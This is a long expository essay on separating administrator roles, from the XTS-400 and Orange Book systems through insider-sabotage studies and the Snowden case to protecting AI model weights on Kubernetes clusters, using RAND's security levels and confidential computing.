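| Task | Integrity level required | Secrecy level required |
|---|---|---|
| Run an ordinary program | 3 or below | Within the user's clearance |
| Shut down the machine | Operator or above, plus a separate permission | No particular level |
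| Back up files to tape | Operator or above, matching the tape drive | The drive's level, and at least as high as the files' |
| Start a new audit file | Operator or above | Highest |
| Read or delete audit files | Administrator or above | Highest |
| Change users' clearances | Highest | Highest |
| Choose which events to audit | Highest | Lowest |

An administrator who changes a clearance and then adjusts the audit settings must therefore change the session's secrecy level in between. A site could use this to create a limited administrator with the highest integrity level but a low secrecy clearance. That person could choose which events to audit but not read the audit trail or open the clearance database.

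This would help prevent mistakes but would not reliably stop a capable and dishonest person. Another command available at the highest integrity level, `tp_edit`, installs programs and gives them privileges, including the power to ignore the secrecy rules. Someone who can install such a program may not need `ua_edit`. Some of the UNIX privileges had the same weakness.

BAE Systems states that administrators should not automatically have access to users' files, apart from necessary exceptions, but these exceptions are broad. The system's file manager lets an administrator read files regardless of the permissions their owners set. The administrator's session must still have at least the file's secrecy level, but the administrator who manages clearances works at the highest level. A user can therefore keep a file from colleagues but generally not from that administrator.

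### One administrator and the audit trail

BAE Systems describes only one administrator role in the XTS-400, which covers clearances, file labels, the audit trail and the installation of trusted programs. None of the system's three main roles is a separate auditor, though BAE Systems says that a product may divide its administrators further, for instance into security and audit administrators. In the 1989 guide, Gligor divided these duties among the security administrator, the auditor and the system programmer.

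Suppose this administrator relabels a Secret file as Confidential for a colleague without a Secret clearance. The system allows this because administrators may change the label of any file. Even with the combined role, hiding the change is harder than one might expect.

The administrator could try to turn off the recording of label changes beforehand. But new audit settings take effect only when the machine restarts, so the system can still record the change to the settings and the shutdown. Other users would probably also notice the restart.

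An administrator can more easily delete the evidence afterwards by removing whole audit files, although the system can record the command used. If that record goes into a newer file, a reviewer will see that somebody removed part of the trail, but not what it contained. Changing a single entry would be harder, because the system has no ordinary editor at the administrator's level and a further internal mechanism protects the audit files. The administrator would presumably need to install a specially privileged program first.

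Operators have less power over the audit trail, since they can see which audit files exist and start a new one but cannot read or remove any. If a site has operators copy the files to tape every day and keeps the tapes away from the administrator, the administrator can destroy little of the evidence by deleting the originals.

The system does not always keep an audit trail. It starts auditing automatically at each normal start unless the startup disk is full, in which case it only displays a message to the operator. It also does not audit when somebody starts the machine from a CD, because it cannot write to the disc. A person who controls how the machine starts can work without being recorded, as with maintenance mode in the 1989 guide. If the system runs out of space for audit records during normal operation, however, it writes the remaining entries to a reserved area and shuts down.

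### What changed from B2

Before the XTS-400, the layer that gave programs their UNIX-like interface was outside the TCB, which is consistent with the B3 rule against non-critical code in the TCB. BAE Systems reports that the developers renamed this layer and moved it into the TCB for the XTS-400. The earlier Orange Book systems therefore appear to have excluded a substantial amount of code that is part of the XTS-400's TCB.

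Most ordinary software is still untrusted. This includes even `ssh`, which encrypts connections to other machines, because the system does not rely on it to enforce the system's policy. Administrators have a small editor for each database, such as `ua_edit` for users and `ga_edit` for groups. Unlike a general text editor, these editors can check that each new value is within the permitted limits.

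The XTS-400 differs most from B2 Multics in its protection against Trojan horses. The Multics `send_admin_command` accepted any command, whereas the XTS-400 lets someone in the administrator role run only commands that already have a high integrity level. This restricts the administrator's mistakes as well as other people's programs.

In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) suggest why this mattered. An early security assessment of Multics had demonstrated that malicious software could subvert the protection mechanism, and they considered this far more important than any individual flaw it found. The malicious software they had in mind included trap doors as well as Trojan horses, and integrity levels help much less against trap doors. If a programmer hides a trap door in `ua_edit` before delivery, the program will arrive with a high integrity level and the kernel will let administrators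 run it.

The XTS-400 has a command that compares its trusted files with stored checksums, which are short values calculated from the files' contents. Any user can run the comparison, but only an administrator can generate new checksums. The comparison should expose a file that a fault or an intruder has altered, but it cannot expose a trap door that was already there when somebody first calculated the checksum. An administrator who alters a file can also generate a new checksum to match.

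### What the site had to decide

The XTS-400 determines which roles a person may use from the clearance an administrator gives them. BAE Systems describes no rule that prevents the same person from being both operator and administrator, and no command that requires two people. As at B2, each site makes those choices for itself.

The site also decides who may use certain commands. For example, starting ordinary programs requires a permission on the user's account, so a site could create administrative accounts without it. Administrators would then need a second account for everyday work, as Gligor had suggested. They could not run an untrusted program while logged in under their administrative name, even at a low integrity level.

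The need to keep a system available can limit its protection against password guessing. By default, the system locks a terminal after five failed login attempts and alerts the administrator. But BAE Systems notes that the locks may not apply to the system console or to administrative accounts, because locking them could leave nobody able to run the machine. Administrative accounts, which are the most valuable targets, may therefore have the least protection against guessing, and the site must rely on controlling who can reach the console.

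Customers could also change what the roles protected by installing trusted applications. BAE Systems and its customers wrote these for the XTS-400, including programs that filter information according to a site's rules. The evaluation of the basic system did not cover these applications, and installing them could invalidate the system's rating because they had privileges of their own. A site that used one had to judge whether the roles were still separate.

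BAE Systems lists a hostile administrator as a threat and responds with auditing and limits on the administrator's role. Yet it also assumes that administrators at the site do not abuse their authority and that they regularly review the audit logs. This response is fairly weak if the hostile administrator is the one reviewing the logs.

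## Did separating the roles reduce insider harm?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether separating the roles reduced insider harm. The Orange Book's evaluators checked whether a product could separate its administrators' functions, and their job ended with the rating. Measuring the effect on harm would have required following customers for years and comparing sites that divided the roles with similar sites that did not.

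The comparison would also have needed a great many administrators, because they rarely do serious harm. Suppose one in 1,000 does so in a given year, and separating the roles halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need records of about 47,000 years of administrators' work from each group of sites. The B2 and B3 systems in use almost certainly never had enough administrators for that.

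The available evidence is indirect. It comes from people who built and tested the rated systems, from collections of insider crime cases at other organisations, and from the case of Edward Snowden, an administrator whose employer later tried to limit what its other administrators could do.

### Records from the rated systems

The Multics evaluators came closest to measuring how well the boundaries withstood attack. Between February and July 1984, according to Van Vleck, they listed 106 possible flaws, investigated 84 and confirmed 70. Three quarters of the flaws were not exploitable, but Sibert remembers five that let any logged-in user take over the whole system. Until Honeywell fixed those flaws, restricting the operator's commands would have done little to stop an operator who also had an ordinary account and knew how to program. The tests did not measure how often anyone at a customer's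 site tried such an attack.

DOCKMASTER, the Multics system that the National Security Agency (NSA) ran for the computer security community, ought to be the best source of field evidence. The NSA shut it down in 1998, according to Multicians, a website about Multics and the people who worked on it. Former users have described arguments there about the Orange Book, but there seems to be no public record of misuse by its administrators. Perhaps there was none, nobody noticed it, or the NSA kept it quiet. The agency was secretive about the system. The website's editor began asking for the Multics evaluation report in the mid-1990s and heard that it might help somebody interfere with the NSA's own use of Multics. Permission to publish the report did not come until 2015.

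The Air Force's computer centre in the Pentagon eventually had six Multics machines, two of which held data at more than one security level. Even a complete list of incidents there would be hard to interpret, because every user of the machines that processed classified data had a clearance. Van Vleck also writes that the designers assumed a locked machine room, trained and trusted operators, and a trusted manufacturer, and left many hard problems to operations staff and field engineers. If nobody at the Pentagon misused a role, vetting and locks could explain that just as well as the separation of roles could.

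User studies also appear to be missing. Rik Farrow's story of the manual with 123 security commands suggests that administrators found such systems difficult, but an anecdote cannot show how many gave up and assigned every role to one person.

### Sabotage by people who had already left

Researchers at the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, collected much better data on insiders in general. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of sabotage between 1996 and 2002 in industries such as telecommunications, banking and government. The researchers read investigators' files and court records, interviewed investigators and company representatives, and traced each case back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. They left out crimes committed mainly for money or to steal information, so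 the results are more relevant to damage to systems than to the leaks that the Orange Book mainly addressed.

The figures appear to strongly support dividing administrators' powers. Of the insiders, 86% had technical jobs, and 38% were system administrators. When hired, 57% received system administrator access and another 33% received other privileged access.

But when they attacked, only 43% had authorised access of any kind, and 59% had left the organisation. The percentages imply that about ten or eleven of the 49 still had at least the privileged access they had started with. Separate roles would have restricted these people most directly.

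The others regained access. In 26% of cases, the employer had not disabled a former employee's access. A third of the insiders used someone else's username and password, and a fifth used an unauthorised account they had created. Some used shared accounts, including those of system administrators. Keeney and colleagues could establish what happened to shared passwords in only 26 cases, but in 65% of those the organisation had not changed them when an employee left.

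One organisation dismissed a system administrator and disabled his account immediately, but forgot to close his remote access and did not change the root password. He came back after business hours and took the system down for three days. Splitting root into narrower roles might have limited what he could do with the old password, but changing the password would have been quicker and probably more effective.

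Separation is more relevant to a case at a defence manufacturer. A system administrator who had built the company's network alone moved its manufacturing software onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company dismissed him for abusing his co-workers, a logic bomb (hidden code set to run later) deleted the only remaining copy of the software. The company put its losses at over $10 million and laid off about 80 people. It had, in effect, divided control of the software from control of the backups, but the division depended on a colleague who did not feel able to refuse the administrator. Clark and Wilson had warned that separation works best between people with different motives and perspectives. This case suggests that the person who holds the backups also needs some protection from the administrator.

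Keeney and colleagues recommended separation of duties and a two-person rule for system administration, enforced by technical controls, so that one person could not release malicious code without help. They also recommended fine-grained access controls, because 61% of the insiders had used only simple methods such as ordinary commands. The advice is reasonable, but they inferred it from the crimes and did not test it. They studied only insiders who had done harm, so their figures cannot be used to estimate how often separate roles stopped other insiders.

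CERT's later work covers more offenders, which gives a better picture of how they behave, but it still lacks a comparison group. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) modelled 54 cases of sabotage, drawn from 150 insider crimes, to show how different causes of sabotage interact.

### How common is misuse now?

Deliberate misuse by insiders now accounts for a small share of the incidents that organisations discover and report. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers November 2024 to October 2025, "privilege misuse" makes up 3% of cases, down from 7% in the previous edition and 8% in the one before that.

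If these are percentages of breaches, much of the fall comes from a rise in other kinds of breach. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) gives a total of 12,195 breaches for the 2025 edition, and Verizon examined over 22,000 for the 2026 edition. On those totals, misuse cases fell from about 850 to about 660, a little over a fifth, while the percentage more than halved.

Verizon also uses "privilege" more broadly than the Orange Book does. Its category covers any unapproved or malicious use of legitimate access, so it includes a sales assistant who copies a customer list. The headline figure does not show how many offenders were administrators or whether their employers had separated any roles.

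According to SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, insiders were involved in 12% of breaches, down from 18%. This is much higher than the figure for misuse, mainly because insiders also cause breaches by mistake.

Separate roles may now matter more against outsiders. According to *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), 83% of the incidents in which an attacker gained extra privileges did not involve a software vulnerability. CIS takes this as a sign that attackers often rely on excessive permissions, poor configuration and stolen credentials. An outsider with an administrator's password has the same powers as the administrator, so a narrower role limits both. CIS was promoting its own configuration guidelines, but its interpretation fits the earlier problem with UNIX privileges,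 where someone could often use one legitimate power to obtain others.

### What access did Snowden have?

Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents from the NSA's classified networks in 2012 and 2013 and gave some of them to journalists. The fullest official account of how he did it is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). One weakness of this account is that the committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, but relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) also records that Snowden and other critics vehemently rejected the committee's conclusions. Those conclusions included harsh claims about his motives, which matter less here than his technical access.

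Snowden worked as a contract system administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii from the spring of 2012. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers. In July he began mass downloads with two tools that the NSA kept on its networks for administrators, and he wrote short scripts to collect numbered web pages automatically. Neither the downloads nor the scripts required advanced skills.

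He then used his administrator's privileges to search other employees' personal network drives and copy what he found. He also persuaded several colleagues to give him their security credentials, which he used to get material he could not access from his own account. One of those colleagues later lost their clearance and resigned.

In March 2013 he took a job as an analyst, which gave him access to more documents. But his new desk did not have the kind of computer he had been using to take files off the network, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old desk after hours to use the one there.

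Separate administrator roles would have dealt with only part of this. A role limited to moving files need not include permission to search people's personal drives, so separation could have closed that route. It would not have stopped him from using colleagues' credentials or from reading whatever his job as an analyst allowed. Mandatory access control would not have helped much either, because he held a Top Secret clearance. The committee's public findings do not break down the 1.5 million documents by how he obtained them, so it is impossible to tell how many a narrower role would have protected.

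The case also shows how hard it is to recognise misuse by an administrator. Because Snowden's job involved copying large amounts of data, his downloads set off no alerts. A fellow administrator noticed that his personal drive was unusually full and asked him about it, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. With a list of the transfers that managers had requested, the colleague could have checked whether they matched what Snowden copied. The auditor in Gligor's design would have faced the same difficulty with a security administrator's downgrades.

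### What the NSA changed afterwards

General Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, announced a two-person rule in July 2013. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (Schneier, 2013) quotes a news report in which Alexander said that system administrators would be able to access or move key information only with another administrator present, and that people would have to enter server rooms in pairs. Alexander warned that the change would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. According to HuffPost, he later said that intelligence agencies were already requiring administrators to have someone with them when accessing sensitive data.

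Bruce Schneier, a security expert, considered the rule effective but expensive. He pointed out that the US Navy had introduced a similar rule for encryption keys after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold keys to the Soviet Union. Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, doubted that the precedent would apply to administrators. Handling a key means moving a physical object according to a set procedure, which a second person can easily watch. Administrators often have to fix problems for which no procedure exists, and they can copy data with almost no effort. This is a good objection, because a second administrator would need to understand each command as well as see it, much like the system programmers whom Gligor wanted to check each other's work.

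Alexander also planned to cut the number of system administrators by about 90%, according to a Reuters report reposted in Equipo Nizkor's *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access* (2013). The agency had about 1,000 of them, according to The World (2013), and intended to automate much of their work. Schneier, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, preferred this approach and estimated that two-person control could double personnel costs. The cuts make two-person control harder to carry out, because far fewer administrators are available to act as the second person for every sensitive task. Whoever controls the automated tools may also hold more power than any of the administrators those tools replaced.

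The DoD Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) reports on the results of seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA began after the leak. The auditors chose these seven because they thought those areas posed a higher risk.

| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A new model of system administration | Complete; it sorted privileged users into tiers according to their tasks |
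| A count of system administrators | Complete |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial; three of the four sites visited had unlocked server racks |
| An additional login check for administrators | Partial; it did not cover all high-risk users |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective; it did not cover everyone |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective; the number rose |
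| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective; the number rose |

The NSA had reported the cut in privileged users as complete in July 2013, but it could not show how many there had been beforehand because it no longer had the spreadsheet that listed them. It took privileged access away from some users, made them apply to get it back, and counted the outcome as a reduction. The DoD Office of Inspector General said the agency should have used the resulting total as the starting point for cuts, but the number increased steadily from then on. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a news summary of the audit, reported that the NSA had culled its system administrators, which probably refers to the first round of removals.

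The two-person measure in the audit applied to rooms, so a second person at the door of a machine room would not have interrupted Snowden, who downloaded the documents from his desk. Alexander had described a broader rule that covered the information itself, but the government has withheld so much of the audit that the public cannot tell how far the NSA applied it. The measure on removable media was more relevant to Snowden's case because it separated the power to use data from the power to take it off the network. However, this was one of the areas where the NSA failed to reduce the number of people involved.

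The NSA defended its record as "a good news story", given how fast it had acted and how complex its networks were. Its technology director argued that nobody could eliminate insider risk. The auditors accepted this and agreed that the NSA had reduced some of the risk. They visited only four sites, not chosen at random, and checked whether the controls were in place. Like the Orange Book's evaluators, they did not measure whether insiders did less harm.

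### Leaks by people who were not acting as administrators

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq when she copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables in 2010 and gave them to WikiLeaks. She did not need an administrator's powers, because her ordinary account let her read the documents. Separating the administrator roles on those networks would not have changed what she could read. Narrower access for analysts, or limits on how much one person could download or write to a disc, might have helped.

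Jack Teixeira is a less clear-cut example because he had a technical job. He helped maintain communications networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a Top Secret clearance, and shared classified information on the chat platform Discord in 2022 and 2023. As far as the public case against him shows, he found intelligence reports by searching for them as any authorised reader could. He typed out some of the material and photographed printed copies of other documents at home.

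Separating security administrators from operators and auditors would not have prevented this either. Least privilege might have, because somebody who keeps a network running usually does not need to read the intelligence reports on it. Supervision was another weak point. The Air Force's inspector general reported in 2023 that members of Teixeira's unit had known about some of his suspicious behaviour but had not fully reported it.

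### Why roles fail to stay separate

Shared and stolen passwords are the best-documented reason that role separation can fail. Keeney and colleagues found this problem repeatedly, and Snowden's use of his colleagues' credentials shows that it can happen even in an agency whose staff have unusually good reasons to protect their passwords. Physical tokens like those Clark and Wilson recommended make an account harder to lend, but a colleague can still log in and let someone else use the session.

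The evidence on unread audit trails is also fairly strong. Logs helped to identify 70% of the saboteurs in Keeney and colleagues' sample, but most organisations discovered the attack only because data looked wrong or a system stopped working. People outside the security staff, including customers, detected the attack in 71% of cases. The logs were useful for finding the culprit after the damage, when investigators knew what to look for, but that would have done little to help a B3 site keep a secret.

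A careful attacker may leave little evidence. Karger and Schell describe how the Air Force team that attacked Multics in the 1970s practised on a duplicate machine before approaching its target, then altered the dates that would have shown which files it had changed. Any monitoring system would have had a single anomaly to detect and very little time before the evidence disappeared.

Giving one person every role is probably common at small sites, but there are few figures. The administrator at the defence manufacturer had run the network alone. In another of Keeney and colleagues' cases, a company's lead developer made sure he had the only copy of an important program's source code. After he was demoted, he wiped his laptop, and the company took several months to recover the code. Dividing roles on a computer would not have worked at either company until its managers gave some of the responsibility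 to a second person.

Emergency access creates a similar gap. If the only security administrator is ill, the site needs another way to change a clearance, and anyone who can use it has the role in practice. Keeney and colleagues list authorised overrides among the weaknesses in procedures and software that insiders exploited or tried to exploit in 57% of cases. They give no separate figure for overrides, so it is hard to say how much damage emergency access causes.

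The risk from maintenance staff is easier to demonstrate than to measure. Under the 1989 guide, the auditor could do little to check the system programmer and even less to check the manufacturer's programmers. Karger and Schell's team put a trap door into Multics on the development machine at MIT to see what would happen. Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon with the rest of the software, so no division of roles there would have kept it out. The trap door was harmless unless one instruction was changed. It was discovered about a year after the team published a report hinting at it, when it returned an odd error during General Motors' audit of its own Multics system. This happened before the B2 evaluation, which brought stricter control of software changes.

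Most of these organisations never separated their roles, so their cases cannot show that separation is a bad idea. A shared root password, for example, is a failure to apply it. But a buyer needs to know how a control performs with ordinary staff who forget to change passwords. The NSA had a strong motive, ample money and direct orders from its director, and its number of privileged users still went up.

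### Harm that nobody recorded

If separate roles prevent a crime, there is no incident to study. An operator with a grudge might find that none of the available commands can change a clearance, and give up. The lack of recorded successes is therefore only weak evidence against separation.

The threat of punishment may not deter many saboteurs. Keeney and colleagues found that 84% acted at least partly out of revenge and that 85% had not considered how severe the consequences might be. But 76% tried to hide their identity, their actions or both, so many did care about being found out. An audit trail they could not alter might have deterred some of them. Spies and leakers may plan more carefully than angry former employees, and so respond differently.

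The case for containment is stronger. About 90% of the saboteurs had started with administrator or other privileged access, which must be far more than the share among all employees. Perhaps equally angry people without such access could not do enough damage to attract the Secret Service's attention. Technical skill could also explain some of the difference, since the researchers were looking for computer crimes. Either way, the pattern supports withholding administrative powers from most employees. It gives less support to dividing those powers among the administrators, because the study did not compare broad administrator roles with narrow ones.

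Separation was also meant to contain honest mistakes and Trojan horses, which Gligor thought more important than malicious administrators. Studies of disgruntled insiders don't measure these benefits. Verizon's 2026 edition suggests that mistakes deserve attention, since "miscellaneous errors" account for 8% of cases and privilege misuse for 3%, though many such errors, like sending a file to the wrong person, have nothing to do with administrators. But if the system blocks an operator from running a security administrator's command by mistake, no breach occurs and the mistake doesn't appear in Verizon's figures. A site could count these refusals in its audit trail and ask the operators what they had been trying to do. Nobody seems to have published such a count for a B2 or B3 system.

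## How do these roles map to AI cluster administrators?

AI developers have a newer version of the problem that the Orange Book addressed. They train and run models on clusters of machines that work together, and they need to protect the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A *cluster administrator* is a person or program with broad control over a cluster's machines, schedulers, storage and accounts. Many cluster administrators could copy the weights.

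The usual reference on protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, and describes five levels of security. Level 3 should stop insiders and criminal gangs, and level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hackers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework to developers' techniques and know-how. Limiting administrators' powers protects these less well than it protects weights, because they are spread over many documents and systems, and people can pass some on in a short conversation.

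### The layers around the weights

Suppose a developer wants to run another copy of a model for its customers. The model's weights are kept in a storage system as encrypted files. A job scheduler chooses a machine with free chips and starts the model's program there. Many clusters schedule jobs with Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across a group of machines. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes one such cluster, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The program proves its identity to an identity system, which records what each person and program may do. If the program has permission, a key management service gives it the decryption key, and the program loads the decrypted weights into the machine's memory.

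Encryption divides power fairly well between storage staff, who can copy the model's files but not read them, and key managers, who have the key but may not have the files. It restricts an identity manager much less, because they can give one account access to both. Someone who controls the scheduler may not need to request access to either, because they can start their own program with the permissions meant for the model's program.

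Other administrators work at lower layers. A person with root access to a machine can normally read the memory of any program running on it, including the decrypted weights. Firmware, the software built into the hardware, starts before the operating system and can change how it behaves. The build pipeline turns source code into the software the machines install, so somebody who alters it can put a trap door in the model's own program, which already has every permission it needs. Somebody who controls the logs can hide what was done at any other layer, though that control gives no access to the weights.

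### Who holds the old roles now?

Developers rarely use the titles in the 1989 guide, but people still do most of the jobs. In the table, a machine image is the template, containing the operating system and other software, from which a machine starts.

| Role in 1989 | Closest match today | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and secure operator | On-call engineers, who keep jobs and machines running | Permission to start a job can bring access to the data the job uses |
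| Account administrator | Staff who manage cloud bills and computing budgets | The account that pays for the cluster may also be able to control it |
| Security administrator | Identity managers and key managers | Many of the accounts they manage belong to programs |
| Auditor | The security monitoring team | The records come from many systems, and some actions leave none |
| System programmer | Platform engineers, who change machine images and deployment pipelines | They work while the cluster is in use, and some of their counterparts work for the cloud provider |

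The first difficulty is the number of machines. Gligor could assume one kernel, one label map and one audit trail. In a cluster, the TCB includes the storage, identity and key services as well as the software on every machine that handles the weights. Platform engineers usually give thousands of machines the same image, so one bad change can reach all of them. But this uniformity also lets the monitoring team compare each machine with an approved copy of its software, as RAND recommends.

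If a developer rents its machines, the cloud provider's staff maintain the hardware and firmware. They have some of the system programmer's power, but the developer neither hires nor manages them. RAND's level 3 allows cloud storage only on machines that the developer doesn't share with other organisations, and no third-party service may access the weights. RAND suspected in 2024 that standard cloud services could not provide the isolation that level 4 requires, although a more specialised service might.

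A cluster that serves customers around the clock has no equivalent of maintenance mode. Its engineers replace the software on some machines while others keep working, so the role Gligor wanted to confine is in use nearly all the time.

Programs also need accounts. According to Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster*, even the machines, the scheduler and the storage plug-ins must authenticate, and the installation process typically creates their accounts automatically. If an audit entry lists only the scheduler, an investigator needs another record to find out who changed the scheduler or told it to act.

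Role dominance has changed too. Platform engineers, the system programmer's successors, now share the top position with identity managers. Platform engineers can alter the machines that check permissions, and identity managers can often add themselves to the platform team. Each team can therefore obtain the other's powers, so a developer gains little by carefully vetting only one of them.

### Kubernetes permissions that give wider control

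Kubernetes uses role-based access control. An administrator can help separate roles by limiting each one to a *namespace*, a named part of the cluster with its own programs and *secrets*, such as passwords and keys. But some permissions give more power than their names suggest, much as some Linux privileges can be used to gain root access. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns administrators about the following.

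| Permission | What it appears to allow | What it can amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Creating workloads | Starting jobs in a namespace | Use of the secrets, storage and program accounts in that namespace |
| Listing secrets | Seeing which secrets exist | Reading their contents |
| Creating persistent volumes | Providing disk space | Access to the files of the machine underneath |
| `get` on `nodes/proxy` | Reading information about machines | Running commands in the programs on those machines |
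| `escalate` and `bind` | Managing roles | Granting rights that the administrator does not have |
| `impersonate` | Acting through another account | All of that account's rights |
| Approving certificates | Issuing credentials | Passing as another user or as part of the system |
| Controlling admission webhooks | Checking requests to the cluster | Reading, and sometimes altering, anything that enters it |
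| Membership of `system:masters` | Full administrator access | Unrestricted access that remains even after someone removes the member's roles |

Operators routinely start jobs, so the permission to create workloads is probably the easiest to grant without realising how much access it includes. An engineer who can start any job in the namespace where a model runs has roughly the same access as the model's own program. The Kubernetes guidance advises treating boundaries inside a namespace as weak and using separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust.

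The guidance also suggests giving administrators an account with few powers and the right to impersonate a stronger one when they need it. Like the B3 rule on assuming the security administrator role, this protects against accidents during routine work, but it does little to stop a dishonest administrator, who can impersonate the stronger account at any time.

All these permissions apply only to requests that pass through the Kubernetes API server, the program that checks permissions and keeps the audit log. Kubernetes' guidance on ways around the server explains that somebody with direct access to a machine's control software, or to the database where the cluster keeps its settings, avoids both the admission checks and the audit log. The database has no widely accepted way to limit what each client may do. Even a client whose certificate is meant only for checking that the database is working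 can typically read and change everything in it. However well a developer divides its Kubernetes roles, they don't restrict a platform engineer who works directly on the machines.

### An example with twelve administrators

If a developer gives each of its 12 administrators full control of the cluster, any one of them can access the weights alone.

The developer then divides the administrators into four operators, three identity managers, three platform engineers and two auditors. Six people can still each reach the weights without help, because the identity managers can grant themselves access and the platform engineers can alter the machines.

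Next, the developer requires a second approver from the same team for both kinds of change. No individual can now reach the weights alone, but any two identity managers or any two platform engineers can. Each team of three has three possible pairs, so six pairs can reach the weights.

A rough calculation shows how much each step might help. It assumes each administrator independently has a 1% chance of turning dishonest in a given year. The last column gives the chance that the dishonest administrators include enough people to reach the weights.

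| Arrangement | Who can reach the weights | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has full control | 12 individuals | 1 − 0.99¹² | 11.4% |
| Four separate teams | 6 individuals | 1 − 0.99⁶ | 5.9% |
| Second approver from the same team | 6 pairs | 1 − (1 − *q*)², where *q* = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ | 0.06% |
| Second approver from the other team | 9 pairs | (1 − 0.99³)² | 0.09% |

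Dividing the roles halves the risk, and adding a second approver cuts it about a hundredfold. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the risks of compromise are not independent across administrators. A dishonest engineer can talk a friend into helping, and an outsider who breaks into one administrator's account may find a way into a colleague's.

In the last row, identity managers and platform engineers approve each other's changes. This gives a slightly higher figure than approval within a team, but it may be safer in practice, because two people who report to different managers are less likely to plan a theft together. It requires each team to understand the other's work well enough to notice a bad change.

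The count of six also assumes that the operators' permissions are narrow. If the four operators can start any job in the model's namespace, ten people can each reach the weights alone. The second-approver rule would not fix this, because it covers only changes by identity managers and platform engineers. The auditors may also have too much access. Monitoring software needs to read information about the machines, and if the developer gives it the broad `nodes/proxy` permission, anyone who controls that software can also run commands. The total could then return to 12.

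Real developers may have far more people to count. RAND's level 3 lets up to 100 people run code of their choice on the weights if the system limits the output, up to 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. Some of the experts insisted that a developer could secure the weights only by cutting the number of authorized people to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

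### Controls beyond the Orange Book

*Multi-party approval* applies the two-person rule to everyday work. At RAND's level 3, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and a full copy of the weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass code approval, whether by using an option to force a change or by editing the files directly.

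Engineers who review each other's work all day may approve a long change from a trusted colleague after only a glance. If the review rule has an exception for emergencies, a dishonest administrator may also be able to create an emergency that qualifies.

With *time-limited access*, an administrator requests a power for a task and the identity system removes it afterwards. RAND's level 3 forbids persistent access for anyone. An engineer who needs root for two hours a week would have it just over 1% of the time, so a stolen password would usually give a thief less power. Time-limited access would also have helped with the former employees in Keeney and colleagues' study who still had access.

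But a thief may be able to request the access too, and an insider can wait for a legitimate task. Two hours is also plenty of time to steal a model, since a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second. Changes made with a permission, such as creating another account for later use, also remain after it expires.

Some developers go further and let people change production systems only through *reviewed automation*. An engineer proposes a change, a colleague reviews it, and a pipeline builds and installs the result. Nobody needs to log in to the machines for routine work. This resembles the prepared command files for Multics operators, but also covers the system programmer's work.

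At level 4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles the weights takes effect, which gives other people time to see and block it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder had suggested waiting a day. The delay helps against an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers and tries to propose and approve a change overnight, but it also holds up urgent security fixes.

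The main weakness of this approach is that the pipeline has more power over the cluster than any administrator, and anyone who can change its rules can remove the review. Reviewers also see only what their colleagues wrote, so a trap door in software from an outside supplier can pass through, as the one in Multics did.

A developer can also send *logs to another team*, which keeps them on separate machines. From level 2 upwards, RAND asks for records that people can add to but not edit. At level 4, hardware must enforce this, for example with a link that carries data in only one direction. A platform engineer could not erase entries that had already arrived, but might still be able to stop a machine from sending new ones. Work done directly on a machine may leave no entry in the Kubernetes log, so the monitoring team needs records from the machines as well. Even with a perfect log, the developer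 may discover a theft of the weights only after it has happened.

The biggest departure from the Orange Book is *confidential computing*, which aims to remove the host administrator from the TCB. The processor sets aside a protected area whose contents the rest of the machine, including root, cannot read. This area can prove to another computer which code it is running, so a key service can release a key only to the expected code. An administrator could still turn the machine off but could not read the weights in its memory. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly supported the idea, although they considered the technology for AI chips immature in 2024.

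Under RAND's conditions, the protected area must resist physical attack, the key to the weights must never leave it, and it must run only audited and signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses.

Current chips do not meet all of these conditions. According to *Security Architecture Overview*, part of a draft standard for RAND's level 5, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area in the machine's main processor, so that processor stays in the TCB. Commercial designs also do not try to stop physical attacks, which matters because a cloud provider's technicians can open the machines. Somebody might also get data out by combining several operations that the system permits individually.

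In the twelve-person example, confidential computing could take the three platform engineers out of the count, but only if they manage only the host machines. If they also write and sign the approved code, they can change the program that reads the weights. Confidential computing moves trust from the people who run the machines to the people who approve the code and the company that makes the chip. This is worthwhile because many people may run the machines, while only a few need to approve code.

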